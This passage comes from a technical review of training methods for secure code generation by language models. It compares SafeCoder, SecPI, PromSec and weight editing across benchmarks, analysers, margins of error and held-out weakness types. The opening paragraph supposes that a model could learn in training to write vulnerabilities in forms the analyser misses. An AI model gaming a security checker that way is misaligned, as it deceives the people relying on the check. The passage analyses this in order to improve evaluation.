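With CodeQL's figures here, a real improvement from 50% to 75% secure code would appear as a rise from 95.2% to 97.6%. An analyser with poor but constant accuracy therefore makes progress look smaller than it is. It exaggerates progress if the model learns during training to write vulnerabilities in a form the tool misses, which lowers the detection rate d, or if the model stops writing the relevant code.

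A sample of 42 programs is too small to estimate these percentages precisely, and CodeQL probably does much better on SafeCoder's own scenarios, many of which come from CodeQL's example code. The human verdicts are also open to dispute. Dai and colleagues give an example of a missed vulnerability in which the program runs a shell script supplied by the user without first checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run the user's script, so whether this is a vulnerability depends on who the user is, information that neither the analyser nor the human reviewer has.

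### Security and function on the same tasks

Dai and colleagues then counted a program as a success only if it passed all its functional tests and none of the three analysers flagged it. On BigCodeBench, SafeCoder and every other method except CodeGuard+ lowered this rate compared with the untuned models. CodeGuard+ improved the rate for some models, but it had an unfair advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its security rules to prevent mistakes they had found by scanning the untuned model's answers to the same tasks.

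PromSec's results with GPT-3.5-Turbo are typical of the trade-off between security and correctness. The security rate rose by about 9 points according to both Bearer and Bandit, but the share of tasks solved fell from 50.8% to 31.7%. The rate of code that was both secure and correct fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

For one model, DeepSeek-Coder, Dai and colleagues examined tasks where the original program worked but was vulnerable and the new one was rated secure but didn't work. Usually, the new program had left out the risky part. In one task, the program had to create files containing random numbers. The original did so with an unsafe file path. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the function header.

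| Method | Tasks of this kind | Risky code removed | Still vulnerable, but missed by the analysers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% | 3% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% | 25% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% | 3% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% | 0% |

SafeCoder has the best result on this measure, removing the vulnerability but breaking the program in 20 of the roughly 146 tasks that the untuned model had solved insecurely. In the other tasks, it left the vulnerability in place, broke the program without removing the vulnerability, or fixed the code properly, but these counts don't separate those three outcomes.

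More of the damage was to programs that needed no repair. Averaged over models and methods, 42% of the BigCodeBench programs that worked and were rated secure stopped working. About 4% of all programs rated secure became insecure. Both figures probably include some noise, since a model that solves a task once may fail it on another attempt, and Dai and colleagues don't compare two runs of the same untuned model.

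The results on SecCodePLT are harder to interpret because nearly every program fails, which leaves little room to measure a decline. GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of the tasks, which Dai and colleagues attribute to their difficulty. The tests may also lower the score, because they compare a program's output with that of one reference solution, and a correct program could return something slightly different.

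Dai and colleagues also propose a gentler score, SAFE, which gives partial credit. A program with any detected vulnerability scores zero, and a secure one that passes a share p of its tests scores

$$\frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1}.$$

Passing half the tests earns 0.38, and passing all of them earns 1. For GPT-4o on SecCodePLT, PromSec lowered the secure-and-correct rate from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised the SAFE score from 0.107 to 0.123. The choice between two reasonable measures can therefore determine whether a method appears to help.

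### A 3% result without a baseline

The most alarming figures come from *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, published by Melissa Tessa and co-authors in January 2026. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose tests check whether code works and whether it is secure. They took ten samples for each of the 67 tasks in which the model completes a program, and counted missing outputs as failures. The table gives the share of expected programs that each checker rated secure. The last column gives the share that were secure and also worked.

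| Method | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o as judge | Tests of function and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% |

CodeQL's figure for SafeCoder is more than 21 times as high as the figure from the tests. Tessa and co-authors conclude that security training systematically damages working code, but the table doesn't establish this because their joint evaluation leaves out the untuned models. SafeCoder's 3.0% comes from CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023. If the original CodeLlama would have scored 2%, the training helped a little, but if it would have scored 10%, the training did a lot of harm.

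A large gap between the share of programs that pass a static analyser and the share that are both secure and correct isn't evidence that security training did harm, because hard tasks and a lenient analyser are enough to produce one. When Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4o on SecCodePLT without security training, CodeQL passed 99.5% of its programs, but only 4.0% were secure and correct.

The tests may also be too strict. For CodeSecEval, introduced in *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), annotators wrote a secure and an insecure program for each task and revised them until the secure one passed every test and the insecure one failed at least one security test. This guarantees that the tests accept at least one secure program per task, but they may reject others.

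One example from Tessa and co-authors suggests that this happens. The prompt is for a function that decodes a login token and loads it with Python's pickle library, which is unsafe because it can run code hidden in the data. The test supplies a token in JSON format instead. For a tampered token, the function must return "Exception is raised, indicating invalid or tampered token." A program that followed the prompt exactly would fail the test. SafeCoder's output was also limited to 256 tokens, which may have cut some programs short.

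Some of the paper's summary figures also need care. Its "consensus" score is supposed to require agreement between all the analysers and the tests. SafeCoder scores 10.2%, but only 3.0% of its outputs pass the tests, so the score probably leaves the tests out. In the abstract, 37 to 60% of "secure" outputs are non-functional, but in the tables these are percentages of all expected outputs.

The remaining results are good evidence that CodeQL's verdict is a poor indicator of whether a program is usable, but they don't show what SafeCoder's training changed. In a later position paper, *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue that the published gains can't be compared at all, because each method is tested with its own data and analysers. That seems right for small differences.

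### Tests that attack the program

A more direct way to check security is to run the program and attack it. For the user-name program from the start of this report, a functional test enters `alice` and checks that the details appear. A security test enters `alice; touch hacked` and checks that no file called `hacked` appears. An empty program fails the first test, and the version that uses `system` fails the second. Neither test depends on how the code is written, so a model can't pass by writing the vulnerability in an unfamiliar form.

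CWEval, which Peng and others published in 2025, has 119 short tasks, many posed in several languages. A program succeeds only if it passes both the functional and the security tests. Wang and colleagues used it to test SecPI.

BaxBench, published the same year by a group that included three of SafeCoder's developers, uses larger tasks. The model has to write the complete backend (the server side) of a small web application. The benchmark then starts the server, sends it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and runs attacks against it. Each of the 28 applications has to be built with 14 web frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. These tasks are much closer to real work than finishing one function, although a model may fail because it doesn't know the framework, which has little to do with security.

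Attack tests raise few false alarms, but they cover only the attacks their writers thought of. A program that deletes semicolons from the user name would pass the test above, but an attacker could still use `&&` to run a second command. Some weaknesses, such as a password written into the code, are also easier to find by reading the program than by running it.

Writing such tests by hand is slow, so most of these benchmarks are small. CodeSecEval has since grown from 180 tasks to 255, according to a later description of *Toward Secure Code Generation*. *SECODEPLT* has more than 5,900 samples in Python, C/C++ and Java, and includes both tests and working attacks. *RealSec-bench* (2026) uses tasks from real projects, where the code that makes an input dangerous may be in another file. It found that prompting models with general security guidelines often produced code that didn't compile. Step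 3 of the usual protocol would have left that code out of the count.

Models may also have seen the tasks in public test sets during training, a problem the *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) raises. For example, CodeSecEval's completion tasks are partly based on an older set called SecurityEval, which draws on example code from MITRE's website. A model could have learned the published fix without any security training.

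### Why more samples don't help much

He and colleagues generated 100 programs in each of 60 scenarios. These 6,000 programs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because programs from the same scenario tend to have the same fault. After ordinary instruction tuning, StarCoder-1B's security rate was 0% in 15 of the scenarios and 100% in another 23. Another thousand samples from any of those 38 would add almost no information. It remains uncertain how the model would do in a situation the researchers didn't include.

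Let S be the number of scenarios, m the number of samples in each, τ the spread (standard deviation) of the true security rates between scenarios, and w the average variance of a single sample within one scenario. The 95% margin of error for the average security rate is then about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+w/m}{S}}.$$

Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but adding samples shrinks only the second. For StarCoder-1B, the spread was about 44 points before SafeCoder training and 25 after, so the table assumes a spread of 35 points. It also assumes an average security rate of 50%.

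| Scenarios | 1 sample each | 10 samples each | 100 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±25 | ±19 | ±18 |
| 29 | ±18 | ±13 | ±13 |
| 60 | ±13 | ±9 | ±9 |
| 119 | ±9 | ±7 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±2 | ±2 |

The margin of error is about 9 points with 60 scenarios and about 13 with 29, whether the model writes ten programs per scenario or ten thousand. One program for each of 60 scenarios is as informative as a hundred for each of 29.

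The row to use also depends on how different the tasks are. BaxBench has 392 tasks but only 28 applications, so if a model makes the same mistake in every framework, its margin is closer to 13 points than to the 3 or 4 that 392 separate tasks would give. Three of SafeCoder's 60 scenarios involve loading a YAML file in Python, and they gave almost identical results.

These margins apply to a single security rate. To judge a gain, it is better to calculate the change in each scenario and measure how much those changes vary. For StarCoder-1B, the average change from ordinary instruction tuning to SafeCoder was 29 points, with a standard deviation of about 48. That gives a margin of ±12, so the gain is between 17 and 41 points. Luck in the choice of scenarios can't explain a gain that large, even if near-duplicates mean that the 60 scenarios count as somewhat fewer independent ones.

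Smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance. The unlikelihood loss added 5 points to this model's security rate, and the self-play method in the previous section beat SafeCoder by 2 points. A study would need nearly 1,000 scenarios to reduce the margin of error to 3 points when changes vary this much between scenarios, and few benchmarks with security tests are that large.

### What a sound report must contain

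Dai and colleagues included untuned models but relied on analysers to judge security, while Tessa and co-authors ran security tests but left out the untuned models. A study that could settle whether training helped would need to report at least the following:

- The untuned model's results on the same tasks, with the same prompts and sampling settings. For SafeCoder, it also needs a version with ordinary instruction tuning alone, since that changes security too.
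- The secure-and-correct rate as a share of all samples, including those that didn't parse, reached the length limit or never appeared.
- The share of programs that work and the share of working programs that are secure, so that readers can see whether the model got safer or simply got worse at coding.
- Security verdicts from tests that run the program and played no part in selecting the training data. If the study also uses analysers, it should check a sample of their verdicts by hand, for the tuned and the untuned model alike.
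- The result for each scenario, and a margin of error based on the number of scenarios.
- Results from several training runs. All the margins above describe one trained model, and another run on the same data could turn out better or worse.

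## Testing for memorisation: new weakness types, new languages and reworded prompts

SafeCoder's large gains come from tests on weakness types that its training data covers, so memorised fixes could explain them. A better test uses a weakness type, language or prompt wording that the security training left out.

Memorised fixes should help only where a training example applies, while a learned skill should also help elsewhere, though perhaps less. But a model that has become worse at coding can also look safer on every weakness type, so a higher security rate on new types is weak evidence of learning unless the programs still work.

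| | Memorised fixes | Learned secure coding | Worse at coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate, trained types | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Security rate, held-out types | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| Secure-and-correct rate, held-out types | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged or lower |

### How to hold out a weakness

The obvious way to build such a test is to train on some CWE numbers and test on the rest. The trouble is that two numbers can have the same fix. These two lines of Python both look up a user by name:

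```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
tree.xpath("//user[name = $name]", name=name)
```

The first line searches a database and avoids SQL injection (CWE-89). The second searches an XML document and avoids XPath injection (CWE-643). In both, the programmer passes the user's text separately from the query, so the text can't change what the query does. A model that had learned this technique from SQL examples might well apply it to XPath. That would be useful, but it wouldn't suggest that the model could also avoid writing a password into the code.

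Scenarios of the same weakness type can also need unrelated fixes. SafeCoder's main test has several scenarios for CWE-327, the use of weak cryptography. In one, the program hashes a password, and in another, it sets the oldest version of the TLS protocol that a connection may use. Moving from one to the other could be harder than moving from SQL to XPath.

To split the data fairly, researchers can therefore group weaknesses by the repair they need, such as keeping data apart from commands or checking lengths before copying, and hold out whole groups. Both halves of a vulnerable and repaired pair should go on the same side of the split, along with any near-copies. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, split their data by commit for this reason.

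Another safeguard is to test models on recent flaws. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tuned models on existing datasets and kept Linux kernel flaws from 2025 onwards for testing. They also checked whether older flaws that appear in both the training and the test data gave the models an advantage, and found that they didn't. In 84% of these cases there was nothing useful to memorise, often because the training data didn't contain the vulnerable function itself. Matching vulnerability reports by number is therefore a poor test for leaks, and comparing the code is better.

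"Held-out" here only means absent from the security training. The pretraining data for all these models covered SQL injection and most other well-known weaknesses. A gain on held-out types means that training on some weaknesses made the model apply what it had already learned about others, not that it produced a new defence.

### SafeCoder on ten held-out types

He and colleagues tested four of their six models on 15 Python scenarios covering ten weakness types that SafeCoder's data doesn't contain. In one, the program connects to a database, and the model should avoid writing the password into the code. In others, the program writes outside text to a log, stores a password in a cookie or runs an XPath query. The table compares SafeCoder with ordinary instruction tuning.

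| Model | Held-out types, ordinary tuning | Held-out types, SafeCoder | Change | Change on trained types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 | +29.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 | +24.6 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 | +21.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 | +26.5 |
| Mean | 57.9% | 59.5% | +1.6 | +25.3 |

The four changes on held-out weakness types average +1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8 and a standard error of 2.9, so the mean change is indistinguishable from zero. On trained types, all six models gained between 21 and 30 points, and about a sixteenth of the average gain carried over to held-out types.

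The standard error accounts for differences between the four models but not for the choice of scenarios, which was the same for all of them. On the weakness types used in training, StarCoder-1B's changes had a standard deviation of about 48 points across scenarios. If the changes here varied half as much, 15 scenarios would give a margin of error of about 12 points either way. SafeCoder could therefore have a real benefit of ten points on new types, but probably not one of 25.

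Several of the held-out types closely resemble trained ones, which makes the result worse for SafeCoder. XPath injection has the same fix as SQL injection, for which the mined data alone has 67 pairs. Running outside text as Python code is much like running it as a shell command. A model that had learned just to keep data apart from commands should have improved on these types. Some models may have, but the paper gives only one average per model, so a loss elsewhere could hide a gain on XPath injection.

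Mistral is the exception, for no obvious reason. CodeLlama has about the same number of parameters and was also trained with LoRA, but it gained only 1.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so it would be worth training Mistral again before giving much weight to its 9.7-point gain. He et al. conclude that SafeCoder doesn't generalise strongly across weakness types.

Memorised fixes would produce this pattern. SafeCoder had already shown a similar limit within a single weakness type, when StarCoder-1B learned to generate long enough RSA keys in Python but not in Java.

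### From injection to memory safety and back

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on SecPI, the method that trains a reasoning model to look for weaknesses before it writes. They sorted weakness types by hand into two groups. The injection group has 27 types in which a program passes untrusted text to something that interprets it, such as a shell or a web browser. The memory-safety group has 15, including reading past the end of an array and allocating too much memory. The two groups usually need quite different fixes, with escaping or separating text in the first and checking sizes in the second.

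They then trained QwQ 32B only on problems whose weaknesses all belonged to one group and tested it on CWEval tasks from the other. Training on injection raised the secure-and-correct rate on memory safety by 8.9 points, and training on memory safety raised the rate on injection by 24.8 points.

The paper's figures contain two errors. The abstract gives the first gain as 9.9 points and the table gives it as 8.9, but the difference is too small to matter. More seriously, the table lists the secure-and-correct rate after injection training as 73.3% and the secure share of working programs as 51.3%. The first figure can't be higher than the second, because it is the second multiplied by the share of programs that work. Most likely, the two rows of totals were swapped and the gains printed beside them are right. The next table assumes this, and its starting values and last column are calculated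 on that basis.

| Trained on | Tested on | Secure and correct | Secure share of working programs | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 42.4% → 51.3% | 47.3% → 73.3% | 90% → 70% |
| Memory safety | Injection | 44.0% → 68.8% | 50.0% → 89.3% | 88% → 77% |

These numbers are consistent with the main experiment, in which the share of working programs fell from 84% to 71%. If the gains had also been swapped, the share of working programs on memory-safety tasks would have risen from 39% to 70%, which does not fit the paper's other results.

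This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something general about security. Some of the apparent improvement comes from worse coding, since in both directions fewer programs worked after training. But the share of programs that were both secure and correct also rose in both directions, which worse coding can't explain.

The training problems were all in Python, which makes the second result more surprising. Python checks array bounds automatically, so ordinary Python code rarely has the buffer overflows common in C. Many of the memory-safety problems were probably about programs that use too much memory, one of the most common weaknesses in SecPI's data. It is hard to see how a model could memorise a fix for SQL injection from such problems.

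The model's training examples might still have mentioned SQL injection, though. SecPI's teacher model lists possible weaknesses before it solves a problem, and it sometimes raises one and then rules it out. Wang and colleagues sorted the problems by their labels, but they don't describe checking the teacher's reasoning for mentions of weaknesses from the other group. Searching the memory-safety examples for words like "injection" would show how often this happened.

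The groups also overlap slightly, because the injection group contains CWE-20, improper input validation, which is broad enough to include checking a number before using it as an array index. Each test used only part of CWEval's 119 tasks, so the gain of 8.9 points could be partly luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for the gain of 24.8. The largest gap in the evidence is that Wang and colleagues ran the experiment on only one model.

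### From Python to other languages

The SecPI paper uses four models to test whether the gains carry over to other programming languages. SecPI's training data is all in Python, while CWEval also has tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. The table compares the gains on those four languages with the gains on the whole benchmark. The "distilled" models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's outputs.

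| Model | Secure and correct, all tasks | Secure and correct, non-Python | Secure share of working programs, all tasks | Secure share of working programs, non-Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | +30.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | +7.2 | +5.3 | +21.8 | +19.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | +7.5 | +6.1 | +21.7 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | +8.4 | +4.5 | +18.9 | +18.5 |

The share of working programs that were secure rose about as much in the new languages as overall. The secure-and-correct rate also improved in all four models, but in three of them the gain was smaller than it was overall, and Llama's gain shrank the most.

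This makes sense given what each method trains on. To display a user's name safely on a greeting page, a programmer calls `html.escape` in Python and `html.EscapeString` in Go. SafeCoder's masked loss concentrates on tokens like these, and learning the Python token doesn't help the model write Go. SecPI also trains the model on the reasoning that comes before the code, in this case that the name will appear in a web page and might contain code. That reasoning applies in every language, and the model can get the Go function name from its pretraining.

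The result doesn't separate the effect of new weakness types from that of new languages, because many of CWEval's weaknesses also occur in the Python training problems. It is weaker evidence than the split between injection and memory safety, but it has the advantage of covering four models instead of one.

### Weight editing on 17 held-out types

Sun and colleagues tested whether direct edits to a model's weights carry over to new weakness types. They edited six models with repairs for nine types, then tested them on 29 prompts covering 17 others. They checked that the editing and test sets shared no CWE numbers or CodeQL rules, and that prompts were less similar across the two sets than within each set.

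Even so, one of the held-out types, CWE-119, is the general category for reading or writing outside a memory buffer. The trained types included out-of-bounds reading (CWE-125) and out-of-bounds writing (CWE-787), so the training data contained the fix for CWE-119 under other numbers.

The table shows results for two of the editing methods, DINM and UltraEdit, as percentage-point changes from the unedited model. Security rates are averages over three sampling temperatures. The HumanEval columns show the change in the share of ordinary exercises solved on the first attempt at the lowest temperature. The paper mostly reports relative changes, which look larger. For example, it reports a rise from 51.0% to 61.3% as +20.20%.

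| Model | DINM, trained types | DINM, held-out types | DINM, HumanEval | UltraEdit, trained types | UltraEdit, held-out types | UltraEdit, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +11.5 | +7.0 | −14.1 | +5.8 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.9 | +7.4 | −13.9 | +6.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +7.0 | +0.8 | −2.4 | +2.8 | +7.6 | −15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +3.7 | +1.0 | −6.5 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
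| CodeGen-6B | +13.6 | +0.2 | −5.7 | +7.6 | +15.5 | −8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −2.7 | +4.5 | −8.1 | +1.3 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Mean | +7.5 | +3.5 | −8.5 | +4.5 | +3.5 | −3.6 |

On average, about half of DINM's gain and most of UltraEdit's seem to carry over. Sun and colleagues conclude that editing is more than memorisation, because part of the injected security knowledge transfers. But the results for individual models differ from these averages.

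UltraEdit improved security on held-out weakness types in only two models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGen, and it damaged the ordinary coding ability of both. In the other four, coding ability stayed the same and security improved on trained types but hardly changed on held-out ones, which is the pattern to expect from memorised fixes. CodeGen's result was the most extreme. At the highest temperature, its security rate on held-out types rose from 54.9% to 78.9%, while its HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. Its security rate may have risen because it could barely write working functions, and so had few chances to write dangerous ones.

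DINM shows much the same relationship, with the two Llama models gaining the most on held-out types and losing the most on HumanEval. However, damaging a model's coding ability doesn't automatically make its code look safer. A third editor, a variant of DEFER, made coding worse in most of the models and also lowered security on held-out types in four of the six.

The results are more encouraging for SafeEdit, which adds ordinary instruction tuning to UltraEdit. On held-out weakness types, it raised the security rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 49.3% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 53.6% to 54.3%, and both models' HumanEval scores also improved. But as with SafeEdit's other gains, the instruction tuning may account for most of the improvement. All these differences in security rate are also small for a test with 29 prompts, where the margin of error on a single rate is about 13 points.

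Sun and colleagues could settle the matter by adding functional tests to the 29 prompts.

### Reworded prompts

If a model has memorised its training examples very literally, rewording a request should undo some of the gain. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* tested this on SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama-7B by having GPT-4o rewrite the comments in SafeCoder's own test scenarios without changing the task.

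| Wording | Security rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | |
| Informal question, as a student might write it | 86.3% | −2.7 |
| All comments but one removed | 86.8% | −2.2 |
| One comment left, turned into a short question | 86.4% | −2.6 |

Deliberately adversarial wording lowered the rate further, though most of SafeCoder's gain survived that as well.

The paper's conclusion that methods like SafeCoder lack robust security seems too harsh for ordinary rewording. With the original wording, CodeLlama's security rate after ordinary instruction tuning was 66.6%, and SafeCoder stays about 20 points above that even with the least favourable of these rewordings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers didn't test a model without SafeCoder on the reworded prompts. If that model's rate also fell by two or three points, SafeCoder's advantage would not have shrunk.

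SVEN, which steers the model with a trained prefix, was more sensitive to rewording. Its security rate on CodeGen-2.7B, initially 93.7%, fell by 9 points with the student's wording but by only 2 with the short question.

SafeCoder looks much worse on CodeSecEval, where the student's wording cut the share of programs that passed CodeQL from 64.8% to 37.3%. But that test counts missing outputs as failures, and SafeCoder produced only 73.4% of the expected programs even with the original wording, so the missing outputs may explain part of the drop.

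The study of weight editing did include unedited models. Sun and colleagues took a single scenario, removing an email address from a database, and varied it slightly, for example by rewriting comments or using a different database library. Averaged over the six models, the security rate on these variants was about 7 percentage points higher with DINM than without editing, and about 4 points higher with UltraEdit. The edits therefore don't depend on one exact prompt. However, the unedited models already wrote secure code around 90% of the time in most cases, so there was little room for the test results to differ in either direction.

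Even a perfect score on reworded prompts would not rule out memorised fixes. SafeCoder trains the model to choose certain tokens after certain code. If the model has memorised that `yaml.safe_load` should replace `yaml.load`, the surrounding code triggers the fix, and changing a comment doesn't alter that code. A small drop in score is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation of prompts, which was never very likely, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle a new weakness.

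### What models learn when they detect vulnerabilities

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models with seven or eight billion parameters to classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, using training data that mixed vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones. Without written reasoning, the models reached F1 scores of 78 to 84%. (F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) But when the safe functions in the test were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, the models classified about 94 to 95% of the repaired functions as vulnerable, because they had learned to recognise the kind of function in which vulnerabilities occur rather than the vulnerabilities themselves.

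Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the kind of data SafeCoder uses, hardly helped. Accuracy on such pairs was only 56 to 58%, and a model could do about as well by calling every function vulnerable, since about 56% of those in the dataset are. Changes that don't affect what the code does, such as new function names or extra spaces, also lowered the F1 scores of non-reasoning models by 4 to 7 points.

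Models that learned to write out their reasoning relied less on how the code looked. They flagged between 40 and 65% of the repaired functions, and harmless edits lowered their scores by about one point at most. But they also missed more real vulnerabilities. Qwen3-8B, for example, caught 61% of them in the ordinary test, down from 84%.

In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on artificial C and C++ programs and tested them on Java. Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged 76% of the safe Java programs before this training, 87% after about 3,100 examples and 100% after about 70,700. Its F1 score hardly changed, because slightly more than half of the test programs were vulnerable, and a model that flags every program in such a test has an F1 score of about 68%.

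The researchers suspected that the model was reacting to familiar names and phrases from C. To test this, they converted the same Java programs to syntax trees, which show a program's structure, and gave them to the version fine-tuned on 3,100 examples. False alarms fell from 87% to 58%. This explanation is plausible for Qwen, but less so for the other model they tested, Llama 3.1-8B, which flagged 99% of the safe programs before any fine-tuning.

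The Linux kernel study came to a similar conclusion. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested 15 fine-tuned detectors alongside untuned models. The best score was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning mostly changed how readily a model answered "vulnerable" and did not improve its ability to tell flawed code from repaired code.

All this makes it more believable that SafeCoder's models learned surface patterns too, but poor detection is only indirect evidence about code generation. A detector has to recognise every unsafe way of doing something, including ways that look almost the same as the safe one, while a model that writes code needs only one safe way that it can use every time. A programmer who always calls `execl` out of habit will never write a command injection with `system`, even if they can't explain what is wrong with `system`. Detectors also train on public datasets with many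 wrong labels, which limits how well they can do.

### Why SecPI carries over and SafeCoder mostly doesn't

One possible reason is that SafeCoder's data is too narrow. It covers 25 weakness types, while SecPI's full dataset covers at least 78. Broader data may help, but SecPI evidently doesn't depend on it. When Wang and colleagues trained only on memory safety data, which covered at most 15 types, the secure-and-correct rate on injection still rose by nearly 25 points.

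SecPI also counts against another possible reason, that imitating good answers teaches a model only those answers, because SecPI works by imitation too. The two methods differ in what the model imitates. SafeCoder's examples contain the repair but not the reasoning that would lead a programmer to it, while SecPI's contain the search for a weakness, which a model can repeat on a problem of any type.

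The best explanation is that SecPI gets the model to use knowledge it already has. Several of Wang and colleagues' results support this. The simplest is that putting their security instruction in the prompt worked nearly as well as training, and a prompt can't teach a model dozens of fixes.

QwQ also wrote its own training examples. It solved the problems with the security instruction in the prompt, and was then fine-tuned on those answers with the instruction removed. Its secure-and-correct rate rose by 8.6 points, compared with 14.0 when the stronger DeepSeek R1 wrote the examples. QwQ's answers contain only fixes it could already produce, so about 61% of the 14.0-point gain needed no outside knowledge.

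Training on 437 examples, a third of the total, raised the secure-and-correct rate by almost 10 points, and adding the remaining 890 raised it by about 4 more. The amount of data would matter more if the model were memorising fixes one by one.

Wang and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for terms specific to the weakness that each CWEval task tests, such as "path traversal". QwQ's reasoning mentioned 14.5% of the relevant weaknesses before training, 39.5% with the instruction in the prompt and 51.8% after training. Keyword matching is a crude measure, since the reasoning can mention a weakness that the code then fails to fix. But the rise with the prompt alone suggests that the model already had information about many of these weaknesses and wasn't using it.

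If this explanation is right, SecPI's limits are different from SafeCoder's. SecPI doesn't need examples of every weakness, but it can't help with one the model didn't encounter in pretraining, such as a flaw in a library released afterwards. For such a flaw, training the model to memorise a few fixes would be more useful than training it to look for weaknesses.

The difference between SafeCoder's and SecPI's held-out results could come from the models as much as from the methods. SafeCoder's results come from models with one to seven billion parameters that don't reason before they write, while SecPI's come from a reasoning model with 32 billion. Wang and colleagues didn't apply SafeCoder to their own models because they considered it unsuitable for reasoning models. Separating the two effects would require training the same model with each method, holding out the same group of weaknesses,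 and checking the results with tests that run the code.

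## Testing the method on other model families

SafeCoder's six models all date from 2023 and have at most seven billion parameters, so few teams would choose one today. A team working with a newer model from another developer needs to know how much of the earlier work it can reuse. "It transfers" can mean three things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

*Transfer of the method* means that repeating the same training procedure with the same data on another model makes that model's code more secure too. The team still has to run the training but doesn't need to collect new data or devise a new method. *Transfer of the data* means that examples built from one model's outputs or mistakes help a different model. This matters for methods such as ProSec, which builds its training set from flaws in the target model's own code. A team can download an existing set if it also works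 for other models, but otherwise every new model needs its own. *Transfer of the trained part* means that a component trained once, such as a small security model, improves another model without retraining.

SafeCoder produces no component that a team could reuse on another model family. A LoRA update trained on CodeLlama is a set of changes to CodeLlama's own weight matrices, and adding it to Mistral's matrices would corrupt them, even where the shapes match. Most published tests therefore examine whether the training method works when it is applied to other models.

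### SafeCoder on six models

He and colleagues compared each SafeCoder model with its pretrained version and with a version given only ordinary instruction tuning. The table gives the security rates. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much the share of flagged programs fell from ordinary tuning to SafeCoder.

| Model | Pretrained | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder | Fall in flagged share |
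|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 79% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 78% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 74% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 70% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 72% |

The six models started between 59 and 70% and all finished between 89 and 93%, so who had built the model made little difference on this test. The models come from only four families, because two are StarCoders and CodeLlama is Llama2 with further training on code. All six also trained on the same security pairs and were tested on the same 60 scenarios, so any scenario that happened to be easy was easy for every model.

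The training setup also varied between models. The coding models and the general-purpose models used different ordinary instruction data. CodeLlama went through the data five times instead of twice, with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) 50 times as high. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, fell from 39.8% to 27.1% with ordinary tuning alone and to 28.6% with SafeCoder, so SafeCoder did not cause the loss. Llama2 and Mistral lost less than a point. A team that applies the method to a new model family should still expect to search for suitable settings again and to check abilities unrelated to code.

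Li and colleagues later ran the released SafeCoder versions of CodeLlama and Mistral on CWEBench, their own set of 93 scenarios in 44 weakness types. On the 20 types that SafeCoder's data covers, CodeLlama's security rate rose from 43.4% for the pretrained model to 67.9%, and Mistral's rose from 48.2% to 64.9%. These gains of about 25 and 17 points are large, but smaller than the 34 points both models gained in SafeCoder's own test.

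On the 24 types outside SafeCoder's data, CodeLlama stayed at about 50% and Mistral fell from about 55% to 51%. (These averages count each type equally and leave out one type for which Mistral has no pretrained figure.) In the original paper, Mistral was the only model with a sizeable gain on held-out types, at nearly ten points. That gain now seems specific to the 15 scenarios in that test.

### Secure-Instruct on four models

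Secure-Instruct trains models on code that GPT-4o and Claude wrote. Li and colleagues applied it to four models, including CodeLlama and Mistral, which are also available in SafeCoder versions. The researchers measured security rates on CWEBench with CodeQL and secure-and-correct rates on CWEval. The table compares the pretrained models with the versions trained on 15,600 secure snippets. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

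| Model | Security rate, CWEBench | Programs that work, CWEval | Secure and correct, CWEval | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
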